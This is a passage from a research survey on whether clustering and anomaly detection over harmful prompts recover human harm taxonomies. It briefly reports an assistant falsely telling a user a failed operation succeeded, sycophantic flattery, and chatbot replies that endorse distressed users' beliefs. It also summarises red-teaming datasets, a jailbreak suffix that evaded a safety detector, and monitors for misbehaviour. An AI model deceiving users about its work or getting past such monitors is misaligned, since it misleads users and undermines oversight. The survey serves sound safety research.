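All the scores so far need human labels. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a method for studying how people use AI, notes this requirement for NMI and ARI. Without labels, researchers can measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, most often with the silhouette score described earlier. If a text is an average of 2 units from the other texts in its cluster and 8 units from those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

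The silhouette score uses only distances and cluster membership, so shuffling the human labels of all 90 prompts would not change it, though the ARI would probably fall to around zero. Clusters can be compact simply because the prompts in each share a language or a template.

*BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026), a study of health misinformation on Twitter, also measured topic coherence, which reflects how closely the words that characterise a cluster belong together. The dataset with the most coherent clusters had the lowest purity, meaning that its clusters matched the labels least closely.

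This limits what the silhouette score of 0.470 for pooled safety benchmarks can show. Bennion and colleagues tried two embedding models, two distance measures and two ways to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, then chose a combination with one of the highest silhouette scores. They acknowledge that UMAP, the reduction method they chose, can distort distances. The score therefore partly reflects the two-dimensional map, which they had selected for how well it separated the clusters. *When Helpers Become Hazards* used the Calinski–Harabasz index to choose ten categories. That index compares the spacing between clusters with the spread inside them, so it doesn't depend on what people would call the categories either.

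### Crosswalks scored by people

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and similar measures require a set of texts sorted under both taxonomies, and they treat each taxonomy as a flat list. A crosswalk can instead compare the category definitions directly. For each category in one taxonomy, human coders decide whether the other taxonomy covers it fully, partly or not at all. Unequal levels of detail are less of a problem because a broad category can match several narrow ones.

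Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Move Fast and Mend Things* to compare a taxonomy built from Reddit posts with MIT's 24 subdomains of AI risk. Two researchers coded the subdomains independently. They agreed on 21 of the 24, with a kappa of 0.79, and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 13 subdomains covered, eight partly covered and three not covered. The coverage rate depends heavily on how they treat partial matches. It is 54% if only full matches count and 88% if partial matches count too.

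Some individual decisions are debatable too. Rowe and colleagues count MIT's subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons as only partly covered, which seems right because the Reddit taxonomy includes cyberattacks but does not explicitly mention weapons development. But they count MIT's subdomain on toxic content as fully covered by categories for mental health crises, deepfakes, misleading content and recommender systems. None of those category names mentions hate speech, which the subdomain includes, so other coders might have chosen "partly covered". High agreement between two coders shows that they applied similar standards, but another team's standards could differ.

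*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls such mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". It accepts a match only if a category's definition fits, and does not infer coverage from the name. A crosswalk should also run in both directions, with coders counting the emergent categories that have no human counterpart. Otherwise, an emergent taxonomy could cover every human category simply by having thousands of narrow categories, just as clusters of one prompt each achieve perfect purity.

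People can also check whether a cluster's title fits its contents, but this doesn't measure the match between two sets of categories, because an accurately titled cluster can still contain conversations from every category in the policy. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 Clio clusters. They judged the titles accurate for 99% of clusters of random conversations and 96% of clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety staff or systems had flagged. In the flagged set, the most common fault was a title that described the type of harm too generically.

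An automatic score could in principle treat subtypes as refinements of a broader category. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found no agreed requirements for a good hierarchy of features, so they proposed some and tested them on image data. One requirement is that a broader feature, such as "tennis", should be active whenever a narrower one, such as "tennis racket", is. Their scores measure whether the features form a sensible hierarchy, without comparing it to a human one.

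### What to compare a score with

An ARI of 0.50 is hard to interpret without the scores of other groupings of the same texts. A fair test needs at least four such comparisons.

The simplest baseline is chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is scaled so that random groupings score zero on average, but individual random groupings score above or below zero, and in small datasets their scores can vary a good deal. Researchers can shuffle the human labels a thousand times, recalculate the ARI each time, and count how often the shuffled labels score as high as the real ones.

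Comparing two human taxonomies shows how much agreement is realistic. AILuminate has one hazard for nonviolent crimes, which would presumably include both fraud and hacking. Combining those two categories gives labels with an ARI of 0.57 against the original three. The algorithm's 0.50 looks fairly good by comparison, since the two human lists agree only slightly better. Against the combined labels, the same clusters have a purity of 1 and an ARI of 0.61. The two human lists should classify the same kind of thing. Egal and Taskin found that all 14 of Llama Guard's definitions and all four of Azure's describe a model's output, so those two would be a reasonable pair for a test on chatbot replies.

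Harmless text helps to separate kinds of harm from ordinary topics. A "fraud" cluster, for example, may just be a cluster about banking. Adding harmless questions about bank accounts, computer networks and mental health to the 90 prompts would help to check this. If those questions join the matching clusters, the algorithm has found topics that the harm categories happen to follow. Harmless datasets also show how well clusters match human lists in general. In the study of maths questions, the best ARI was 0.49 for the larger dataset and 0.11 for the smaller one, so an ARI of 0.4 for harmful prompts would not show that harm has an unusually clear structure. The smaller dataset scored low partly because its largest "skill" category, with 22% of the questions, was a placeholder for questions with no skill listed, which clustering by content would not be expected to group together.

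Karbasi and colleagues also tested whether a closer match makes clusters more useful. They replaced the human skills with clusters in a model that predicts whether students will answer correctly. The best clusters raised its AUROC from 0.737 to 0.784 in the larger dataset and from 0.713 to 0.740 in the smaller one. These results come from the best of 96 settings, chosen on the test data, but every setting that used one of the two embedding models beat the human skills. Clusters closer to the human skills did not consistently predict better. A harm detector with a low ARI could likewise have found divisions useful for some purpose, but researchers would have to test that separately.

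Researchers should repeat the clustering, because k-means starts from random positions and can give different results on the same data. If two runs have an ARI of only 0.5 with each other, a match between one of them and a human list may not appear in another run. The best score from dozens of combinations of settings will usually be higher than a typical one, so researchers should either fix the settings before seeing the labels or report the full range of scores.

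### Scores for harmful text

A brief search of preprints found no study that reports an ARI or mutual information between clusters of harmful prompts and their safety labels, though a wider search might find one. Some studies rely on plots instead. *HarmProfile* (2026), for example, plots harmful texts on a two-dimensional map and colours them by 15 human categories. Hate, privacy and sexual content form tight groups, while fraud and illicit activity are more spread out and partly overlap. The map suggests that the categories are related to the embeddings, but the colours show the viewer where each category is, and a clustering algorithm run without the labels might draw the boundaries elsewhere.

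*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest ARI for harm categories, from the probe-weight experiment described in the first section. Each of the 55 probes had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. The ARI was above zero in 14 of the model's layers and below zero in 18. Shuffled labels would produce roughly the same result, so the best layer alone would have misleadingly suggested some agreement.

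For a related kind of text, Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, report a much closer match. They clustered messages designed to override a chatbot's instructions and compared the clusters with labels for how the messages were constructed. A language model had assigned the labels, using a procedure that people verified. The agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. It depended partly on instructing the embedding model to represent how a message is built and not what it asks for, since agreement was clearly lower without that instruction.

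## Do clusters of harmful prompts match benchmark categories?

Bennion and colleagues concluded that harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks "naturally" form six harm categories. If that is right, other researchers using different data and tools should find roughly the same six.

### Six clusters from five benchmarks

The researchers planned to use 1,635 prompts from each of five benchmarks (Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate), or 8,175 in total. They dropped prompts of extreme length, embedded the rest with a small model called MiniLM, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and grouped the points with k-means. Several combinations of settings had statistically similar silhouette scores, so they chose the fastest, which scored 0.470.

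The researchers kept six clusters, although the elbow method gave five. This method looks for the number beyond which extra clusters barely reduce the spread inside each cluster. GPT-4 then named the clusters, and the paper lists five of the names: "Hate/Identity Hate", "Suicide and Self Harm", "Guns/Illegal Weapons", "PII/Privacy" (PII is personally identifiable information) and "Criminal Planning". The sixth is probably "Controlled Substances", which the researchers mention as a neighbour of "Criminal Planning" on their map.

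This apparent rediscovery of the Aegis taxonomy is circular because Aegis was used at every stage. It supplied about a fifth of the prompts, guided the number of clusters, and provided the list of possible names. The other benchmarks do little to reduce this circularity, since BeaverTails has 14 harm categories of its own and AILuminate has 12.

K-means with six clusters typically gets a silhouette score between 0.35 and 0.4 on points scattered evenly over a square, where there are no groups to find. The benchmark prompts scored higher, but perhaps partly because of the researchers' settings, which included configuring UMAP to produce tight clusters.

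Prompts about hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and crime probably differ enough in wording for an embedding to separate many of these topics. It is hard to say how many, because GPT-4 named each cluster from four prompts near its centre, and the clusters probably averaged more than 1,000 prompts.

A better test would be to cluster the BeaverTails prompts alone and use the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how well the clusters match the 14 BeaverTails categories, which the prompts are already labeled with. Using one dataset would remove most differences between sources. As with Clio's synthetic conversations, a high score would not show how real misuse divides into groups.

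### Subject or source

Those differences matter in the pooled data because GretelAI's long prompts could partly explain the privacy cluster. Bennion and colleagues coloured the prompts on their map by benchmark, but readers would need counts of each benchmark's prompts in each cluster to judge how closely the clusters follow the benchmarks.

Such counts exist for a similar collection. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, pooled 14,791 conversations from four sources. Three were red-teaming projects, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave: one run by Anthropic, one at the DEF CON hacker conference and one of Google DeepMind's own, called STAR. The fourth was a set of real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable. The researchers reduced the embeddings with UMAP and formed 20 clusters, a number they had fixed beforehand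 so that people could inspect each one. Six of the clusters give an idea of the range:

| | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests for help with malicious acts** | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| **Racism** | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
| **Maths** | 7 | 359 | 1 | 70 |
| **Model unable to respond** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 168 |
| **Demographic hate** | 346 | 150 | 385 | 69 |
| **Politically sensitive** | 127 | 120 | 261 | 181 |

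In 16 of the 20 clusters, more than half of the conversations come from a single source. If we treat the source as the "true" category, the clusters have a purity of 0.66. Putting everything in one cluster would give 0.27.

Some of this is a real difference in subject. Many STAR participants were instructed to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, so it is unsurprising that STAR dominates a racism cluster. But this means the clusters partly reproduce the instructions. The conversations that users flagged were most often about advice or computer code, or contained refusals, and none of these is a category in a typical harm taxonomy.

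Two people independently named each cluster, whereas in Bennion and colleagues' study GPT-4 picked names from the Aegis list. They disagreed on only two of the 20 clusters, and they chose some names that are not on the Aegis list, such as "Math" and "Refusal, AI training". Refusals appear in the model's replies, so a method that clusters whole conversations can group them by how the model behaved as well as by what the user wanted.

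### Attacks collected without a taxonomy

Circularity is less of a problem when people choose their own topics. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. The workers saw a brief list of example topics but otherwise decided for themselves what to try. Their 38,961 attacks form a much-used Anthropic dataset, which STAR later sampled.

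The researchers represented each conversation by averaged activations from one of their models, mapped the conversations with UMAP, and circled and named groups by hand. Some groups were familiar, such as attempts to get discriminatory replies. Others surprised them, including a small group about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways. People could recognise categories on the map, but it doesn't show how well an algorithm would have found them, because people drew the boundaries.

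Reviewers also tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics. They often chose "Other", and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to cover everything. GPT-4 never chose "Other" for the benchmark clusters, perhaps partly because it saw only prompts near the centre of each cluster, which are likely to be typical. The reviewers also had to tag unusual attacks.

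Even this collection has patterns that come from how people produced it. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. A tight cluster could therefore come from one worker reusing a template. No attack used the models' ability to write code, so a cluster of requests for malicious programs could not have appeared.

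Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, later clustered the same attacks with BERTopic, a tool that also lists the characteristic words of each cluster. It found 38 topics and left 11,365 attacks (29%) unassigned. The researchers then matched the topics by hand to the five broad categories of the existing Do-Not-Answer benchmark. For example, they matched a topic with the words "drugs", "drug" and "cocaine" to "Making & Smuggling Drugs", which comes under "malicious uses".

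To check the result, Harandizadeh and colleagues compared it with tags that crowdworkers had given to 742 of the conversations. Agreement was at least substantial for malicious uses, for discriminatory or hateful content, and for information hazards, such as leaks of private data. It was poor for misinformation and for harms that arise from talking to a chatbot, such as emotional dependence. On the map, the misinformation attacks were scattered and the chatbot-interaction attacks overlapped other categories. The researchers thought the cause might be either the tags or the algorithm, and they dropped both categories from the rest of their analysis.

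This is better evidence of rediscovery than the benchmark clusters, because nobody collected the attacks to fill the five categories. But the categories are very broad. Malicious uses and discrimination together account for 81% of the attacks that BERTopic assigned to a topic, and a cluster about drugs counts as a match if it falls anywhere under malicious uses. The failure on misinformation is unsurprising. False claims can be about vaccines, elections or almost anything else, so a method that groups texts by subject would probably scatter them.

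The number of clusters depends heavily on the method. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) applied k-means to a selection of opening messages from the same collection and chose four clusters using the elbow method. It tried only one to ten clusters, so it could not have found the other study's 38. The two studies used different subsets and embeddings, and neither number is wrong. If one collection can reasonably be divided into either four clusters or 38, it is hard to see six as the natural number for harm in general.

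### How high the scores are

In the workshop paper *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) clustered harmful questions and calculated the ARI between the clusters and seven harm labels. The preprints in the previous section don't report this score. Some of the questions came from Anthropic's collection, and language models wrote the rest from lists of concerns or from Wikipedia's list of crimes.

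The researchers wanted to find the subjects on which a given model is most likely to answer harmfully, so they scored only the five clusters with the most harmful replies. Their simplest method, which used HDBSCAN to cluster the questions by meaning alone, had an ARI of 0.18. Three other methods also used ratings of how harmful the model's replies were, which makes them weakly supervised. Across all four methods and five models, the ARI ranged from 0.04 to 0.33.

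These scores are low. The harm labels came from a classifier trained on embeddings from the same model that supplied the embeddings for clustering, which probably raised the agreement, even though the researchers reviewed and corrected the labels. But the clusters were small, at about 43 questions each for the simplest method, while the seven labels were broad, and splitting a broad label across many small clusters lowers the ARI.

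Splitting explains only part of the mismatch. Kour and colleagues found that the regions where models gave harmful answers often crossed label boundaries. They also noticed that many questions fitted more than one label, and suggested that giving each question several labels might work better. If questions do need several labels, no method that puts each one in a single cluster could fully match them.

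On one of the study's models, GPT-NeoXT, the method with the best silhouette score (0.30) had an ARI of only 0.06, while the method with the worst silhouette score (0.13) had the best ARI (0.25). Choosing settings for a high silhouette score, as Bennion and colleagues did, may therefore reduce agreement with the human categories as easily as increase it.

### What cut across the given categories

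Two other studies started with preset categories and used clustering to look for finer or different divisions. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* clustered its 2,160 crisis scenarios as well as the harmful replies described earlier. The best first split produced two groups (silhouette score 0.273), and further splits produced 12 clusters. The researchers interpreted the first split as separating eating disorders from everything else, but the eating-disorder side contains a cluster of 117 scenarios mainly about psychosis as well as one of 370 mainly about anorexia.

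Another possible explanation, suggested by the cluster sizes, is that the algorithm partly recovered the 18 real cases behind the study rather than general kinds of crisis. The study generated 120 scenarios from each case. Three clusters are mainly about psychosis and contain 117, 122 and 161 scenarios, and the anorexia cluster is close in size to the 360 scenarios generated from the three anorexia cases. Counting how many scenarios from each case fall into each cluster would show whether this happened.

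Even so, the finer division was useful because a single psychosis score would hide differences between the clusters. Chatbot replies improved the situation 34.8% of the time in one psychosis cluster and 55.5% in another. This gap could come from different kinds of psychosis or from three particular stories.

The harmful replies cut across the conditions more clearly. Two of the smaller clusters each mix at least three:

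- **Emotional validation without guidance:** 31.8% addiction, 29.5% suicide and 26.1% depression.
- **Reinforcing paranoia and distrust:** 34.0% psychosis, 26.6% homicide and 22.8% suicide.

These clusters describe what the chatbot did wrong rather than the user's condition, which is the basis of the preset categories. The clusters would be more useful to a developer who wanted to stop a model from endorsing whatever a distressed person believes. A clinician deciding which patients are at risk would probably prefer the preset categories.

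Some divisions between clusters depend on which model wrote the reply. Llama 4 Maverick wrote 98.4% of the replies in one cluster, which consists largely of the sentence "I can't help with that". The category "aggression escalation" splits into two clusters, both described in very similar terms as endorsing a user's anger. Gemma 3 wrote 74.0% of the replies in one, and Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role play, wrote 59.6% in the other. The refusals are still a failure, because they leave a person in crisis without help. But the split between the aggressive replies could largely reflect the two models' writing styles, and it might disappear with a different set of models.

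*HarmProfile* restricted its clusters more. It first set 15 harm categories and 57 subcategories, drawing on safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks. The researchers collected more than 80,000 harmful texts that 23 language models had written to fit those subcategories. For 15 representative subcategories, such as malware, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and financial scams, they used BERTopic to find detailed topics, which GPT-5.5 combined into 131 named clusters. Every cluster lies within one of these 15 subcategories, so this method could refine the taxonomy but could not produce a cluster that spanned several subcategories.

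Some themes still recur in cluster names across several of the taxonomy's categories. Fabricated or synthetic media, for instance, appears under doxxing, election interference, financial scams, human trafficking and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Deepfakes might have formed their own cluster if the researchers had pooled the texts before clustering them. But a text about a deepfake scam might also have stayed with the other scams, because most of its words are about money.

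The jailbreak subcategory, unlike most of the others, is defined by technique. Of its 11 clusters, which hold 1,778 texts, only one, with 231 texts, is named only for getting around rules and refusals. The other ten, with 87% of the texts, are named after what the attacker wanted, such as malware, hazardous materials or fraud. Among the crisis replies, the preset categories were subjects, but several clusters were about the manner of the reply. We should expect this pattern if clustering within a category groups texts by features that the category doesn't specify. A cluster that cuts across a taxonomy may therefore reflect a second way of sorting the same texts rather than a kind of harm missing from the list.

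## What does a detector trained only on safe text find?

The studies in the previous section clustered text that people had already collected as harmful or suspicious. Anomaly detection learns only from safe text, so it could in principle flag a kind of harm that no taxonomy mentions. A guard model is less likely to do so because it learns from examples of harms that people have already thought of.

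An anomaly detector gives each text a single score for how unusual it is, rather than assigning it to a category. To compare its output with a harm taxonomy, a researcher would have to sort the flagged texts into groups. If most of the flagged texts are harmless, most of the groups will be too.

### How FreqMask-KM scores a text

The first section introduced the idea behind the detector that Chen and colleagues built, which scores a text by its distance from clusters of safe text. The detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

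1. The researchers record the language model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of its response to each of the roughly 206,000 safe examples.
2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on the same safe examples, converts each list of activations into 16,384 features.
3. K-means sorts the safe examples into between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model.
4. The researchers count how often each feature is active across all the safe examples, and keep only the most frequent ones. This selection, the "mask", has between 25 and 400 features.
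5. For a new text, the detector finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the differences between the text and that centre on the selected features. If the total is above a threshold, the detector flags the text as unsafe.

Suppose the mask has three features, and the nearest centre has the values 4, 1 and 0. A new text with the values 4, 6 and 1 gets a score of 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. If 5% of safe examples score above 5 and the researchers accept that rate of false alarms, they can set the threshold at 5, and the detector will flag the new text.

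A text with the values 0, 1 and 2 would also score 6, though it differs from the centre in other ways. The score measures only how far a text is from the centre, so it can't distinguish fraud from self-harm.

### Results on three unsafe datasets

Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on six language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The unsafe examples, about 314,000 per model, were harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and HarmBench attacks generated by eight algorithms. The researchers calculated the AUROC for each source and averaged the three scores.

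On the five larger models, FreqMask-KM's average AUROC was between 0.856 and 0.937. A linear probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to flag 5% of safe examples. FreqMask-KM then caught between 26.4% and 67.5% of unsafe examples, depending on the model, while the probe caught at least 90.5%. On the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was only 0.762.

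These are good results for a method that never trains on unsafe text, but the researchers did use unsafe examples to choose its settings. They selected the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, and these choices can matter a great deal. With 100 clusters on the model Qwen3, a mask of 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378, which is worse than guessing, while a mask of 200 gave 0.915. A developer with only safe examples would have had no obvious way to tell which was better. The detector had also been trained on text in the style of the test data, because some of the safe examples came from the same benchmarks as the unsafe ones.

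Detection may not require SAE features. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe activations as a combination of bell-shaped distributions and needs no SAE, had an average AUROC of 0.903 on the five larger models, against 0.904 for FreqMask-KM. FreqMask-KM's score is therefore weak evidence that individual features correspond to kinds of harm. Researchers can only check that by looking at what each feature responds to.

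### Harmless but unfamiliar text

Chen and colleagues then added two harmless datasets that the detector had not seen: HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, and ordinary requests for help from the HH-RLHF dataset. The table shows the results for FreqMask-KM. "False alarms" are the share of the new harmless examples that it flagged, at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe ones.

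| | Original AUROC | AUROC with new harmless text | False alarms on new text | AUROC after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 1.5B** | 0.762 | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 |
| **Ministral 8B** | 0.914 | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 |
| **LLaMA3 8B** | 0.937 | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.915 | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 |
| **GPT-oss 20B** | 0.900 | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 0.856 | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 |

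For three of the six models, the detector's AUROC was below 0.5, so it ranked harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text over half the time.

The drop in AUROC probably has more than one cause. The original figures average the results from the three unsafe datasets, while the later ones pool all the unsafe examples, so larger datasets count for more. On LLaMA3, the detector caught 45.7% of unsafe examples in the original evaluation but only 13.7% in the later one, even though both used a threshold based only on familiar safe text. This suggests that the detector does much worse on some unsafe datasets than on others. The false alarms are clearer evidence of the problem with unfamiliar text, because they don't depend on the unsafe examples.

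The last column shows the effect of calibration. The researchers labelled 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540), and used them with half of the familiar safe examples to adjust the scores separately in each cluster. For example, they could lower all the scores in a cluster that contained mostly harmless text, or reverse the ranking within a cluster. Reversing the ranking was sometimes necessary because every model had clusters in which unsafe text was closer to the centre than safe text.

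Calibration raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. Chen and colleagues' other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the SAE to each cluster and flags text that the adapted SAE reconstructs badly. Its AUROC reached between 0.976 and 0.990. False alarms on the new harmless text fell to 4.1% or less for both detectors.

This is a large improvement for a modest amount of labelling, but the labelling makes the detectors weakly supervised. The harmless text in the final test came from the same two datasets as the calibration examples. The experiment shows that developers can calibrate a detector to accept a new source once they know about it, but a third, unfamiliar source might cause as many false alarms as the first two did.

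In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on a restricted set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from that set. They combined its score with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from the average for safe conversations, relative to how much safe conversations normally vary. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the combination raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%.

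The same combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but only 1.8% of answers containing insecure code. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. By the combination's measure, those conversations were much more unusual than the insecure code. When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples, the false alarms fell to 7.6% and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. This fix is easy, but someone first has to notice that the flagged conversations are harmless.

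Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It helped detect extreme flattery, where many of the words are unusual. It did poorly when an assistant falsely told the user that a failed operation had succeeded. Such deception can do real harm, but it added only a few unusual words, which made little difference to the average over the whole conversation.

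People can also get a model to produce harmful answers that a detector treats as normal. Chen and colleagues attacked LLaMA3 with a known method that adds text to a request to make the model less likely to refuse. The attack succeeded for 49 of 50 harmful requests, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack wasn't designed to avoid the detector.

### What counts as normal

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for training on safe text alone. They argue that developers should describe safe use well instead of trying to list every harm. Their detector, T3, uses three embedding models to compare each new text with its nearest neighbours among harmless prompts. After training on about 40,000 such prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on a well-known collection of hateful tweets.

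This doesn't necessarily mean that T3 detected hate. The harmless examples in the test came from the same kinds of source as the training data, mostly instructions to chatbots, while the hateful ones were tweets. A detector could separate them fairly well by flagging texts that looked like tweets.

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection but placed 124 hateful tweets among 4,163 normal ones. Its best combination of embedding and detector had an AUROC of just 0.64. This score isn't directly comparable with the one from Ganguly and colleagues, because *TAD-Bench* used different methods and its detectors had to learn from a mixture of normal and hateful tweets. Still, much of the difference probably comes from what the hateful tweets were compared with.

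In the same benchmark, the best AUROC was 0.96 for email spam and 0.56 for offensive language. Cao and colleagues explain that spam forms compact clusters in the embeddings, while hateful and offensive messages are scattered among normal ones. Spam often contains odd spellings and web links, but a hateful message may use ordinary words and depend on context. If researchers built a taxonomy from the anomalies in this kind of data, spam would probably get a clear category and hate might not get one, more because of how people write spam than because of which harm matters more.

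The choice of embedding also affects what counts as unusual. *Text-ADBench* (2025) ran the same ten detectors on the same spam text messages with different embeddings. Their average AUROC was 65% with one version of an embedding based on the model LLaMA-2 and 92% with a version that had received further training.

T3's results on other data fit this explanation. Its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.73, depending on the version, on harmful requests from BeaverTails, many of which presumably read like ordinary questions to a chatbot. Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether T3 and other methods could separate the better and worse responses in HH-RLHF, which often differ by only a few words. None did much better than chance, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute partly to the large amount of profanity in the "safe" responses.

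But T3 did well on one test where the safe and harmful prompts were more alike. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse because they sound dangerous, and prompts that really are harmful. T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 when its safe examples were 3,500 of the harmless prompts, though it would have had to flag at least 22% of the harmless prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Genre is less likely to explain this result, although the two sets might still differ in style. The result suggests that anomaly detection can find something closer to harm if the safe examples cover sensitive subjects well. But people have to choose those examples by deciding which subjects are sensitive and which requests about them are acceptable, and much of a harm taxonomy consists of the same decisions.

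### What a million messages would produce

The tests above contain far more harmful text than most real traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A detector with FreqMask-KM's results on LLaMA3, which caught 45.7% of unsafe examples and flagged 5% of safe ones, would sort them like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 457 | 49,950 |
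| **Not flagged** | 543 | 949,050 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged messages would be harmful. If a researcher sorted all 50,407 into 20 equal clusters of about 2,520 messages each, the harmful ones would make up less than a fifth of a cluster even if they all landed in the same one. The resulting categories would mostly describe unusual harmless text, such as messages in rare languages, pasted computer output or experimental poetry.

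The result depends on the assumed share of harmful messages. If one message in 100 were harmful, about 8% of the flagged messages would be harmful (4,570 of 54,070). The estimate could also be too optimistic. At the 13.7% detection rate from the pooled unsafe examples, the detector would flag only 137 of the original 1,000 harmful messages, and unfamiliar kinds of harmless text would add more false alarms.

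A supervised detector has the same problem to a lesser degree. The linear probe caught 90.5% of the unsafe examples on LLaMA3, so it would flag 905 harmful messages, but at a 5% false-alarm rate these would still be under 2% of all the messages it flagged. A stricter threshold would help both detectors. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, a detector that still caught 457 harmful messages could flag only about one in 2,200 harmless ones. FreqMask-KM would presumably catch fewer harmful messages at that threshold, and only the most unusual ones, which may not be typical of harm in general.

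Anomaly detection could still help find new categories if people reviewed the flagged messages first and clustered only those they judged harmful. Their idea of harm would then influence the result. A reviewer working from an existing policy might discard the messages that the policy failed to anticipate.

### Where unsafe text lands among the safe clusters

FreqMask-KM compares every new text with the nearest cluster of safe examples, so it assigns unsafe text to clusters too. Chen and colleagues found that half of the unsafe examples fall in just two to nine clusters, depending on the model, and that many of the other clusters contain none. On LLaMA3, one cluster has 60,372 unsafe examples and only 510 safe ones.

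The concentration of unsafe text in a few clusters is not specific to harm, so it does not show that those clusters represent particular harms such as hate or weapons. The new harmless text was even more concentrated, with half of it in one to three clusters, none of which were among those that held half of the unsafe text. The researchers also measured what share of each group would have to change clusters to match the distribution of the training data. On the five models with reported figures, it was 62–73% for unsafe text, 76–90% for new harmless text and 10–17% for safe text from the original sources. Most text from a small number of unfamiliar sources probably concentrates in a few clusters.

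The unsafe examples came from only three datasets, so the clusters might separate ToxiGen from HarmBench, or one attack algorithm from another. They might also reflect how the model replied, since the activations come from the end of its response. A cluster of short refusals or of long lists of instructions could include several kinds of harm.

The features give little sign of separate harm types either. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the selected features active in most of the safe examples and those active in most of the unsafe ones. In a typical cluster, at least 94% of the features listed appeared on both lists. Safe and unsafe examples differed mainly in how strongly these features were active.

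The method may partly explain this. The mask keeps the features most often active in safe text, so it would probably discard a feature that responds only to instructions for making a bomb. The overlap shows that FreqMask-KM can detect unsafe text without such features, but the model may still have them.

The test suggested earlier for BeaverTails prompts would work here too. Researchers could assign each unsafe BeaverTails example to its nearest safe cluster and compare the clusters with the dataset's harm labels.

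Chen and colleagues give no results by harm category, and they report separate scores only for HarmBench. FreqMask-KM's AUROC on HarmBench was 0.956 for LLaMA3, 0.966 for GPT-oss and 0.828 for Gemma. The overall averages imply that the other two datasets averaged about 0.93, 0.87 and 0.87 on the same models. HarmBench was therefore easier than the other datasets, on average, for LLaMA3 and GPT-oss but harder for Gemma, so which unsafe text looks most unusual depends on the model.

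## Do language models represent harm as one thing or many?

A detector that reads a model's activations can only separate kinds of harm that affect those activations differently. If all harmful requests changed the activations in the same way, the detector could tell that a request was harmful but not whether it concerned fraud or self-harm. A clustering algorithm would have a better chance of finding the human categories if each kind of harm had its own effect on the activations.

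Researchers have given different answers, partly because they examined different things. Shah and colleagues trained probes to recognise 55 kinds of harmful question and found that nearly all the probes pointed in one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions in two broad groups. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and found some that matter for several types of harmful answer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found separate directions for six kinds of moral concern, but clustering did not recover those six kinds.

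Joad et al. and Reblitz-Richardson compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.2 suggests that two directions have something in common.

### What one dominant direction means

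Suppose n directions have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, c. Each direction is then the sum of a part that all of them share and a private part that is perpendicular to all the other private parts.

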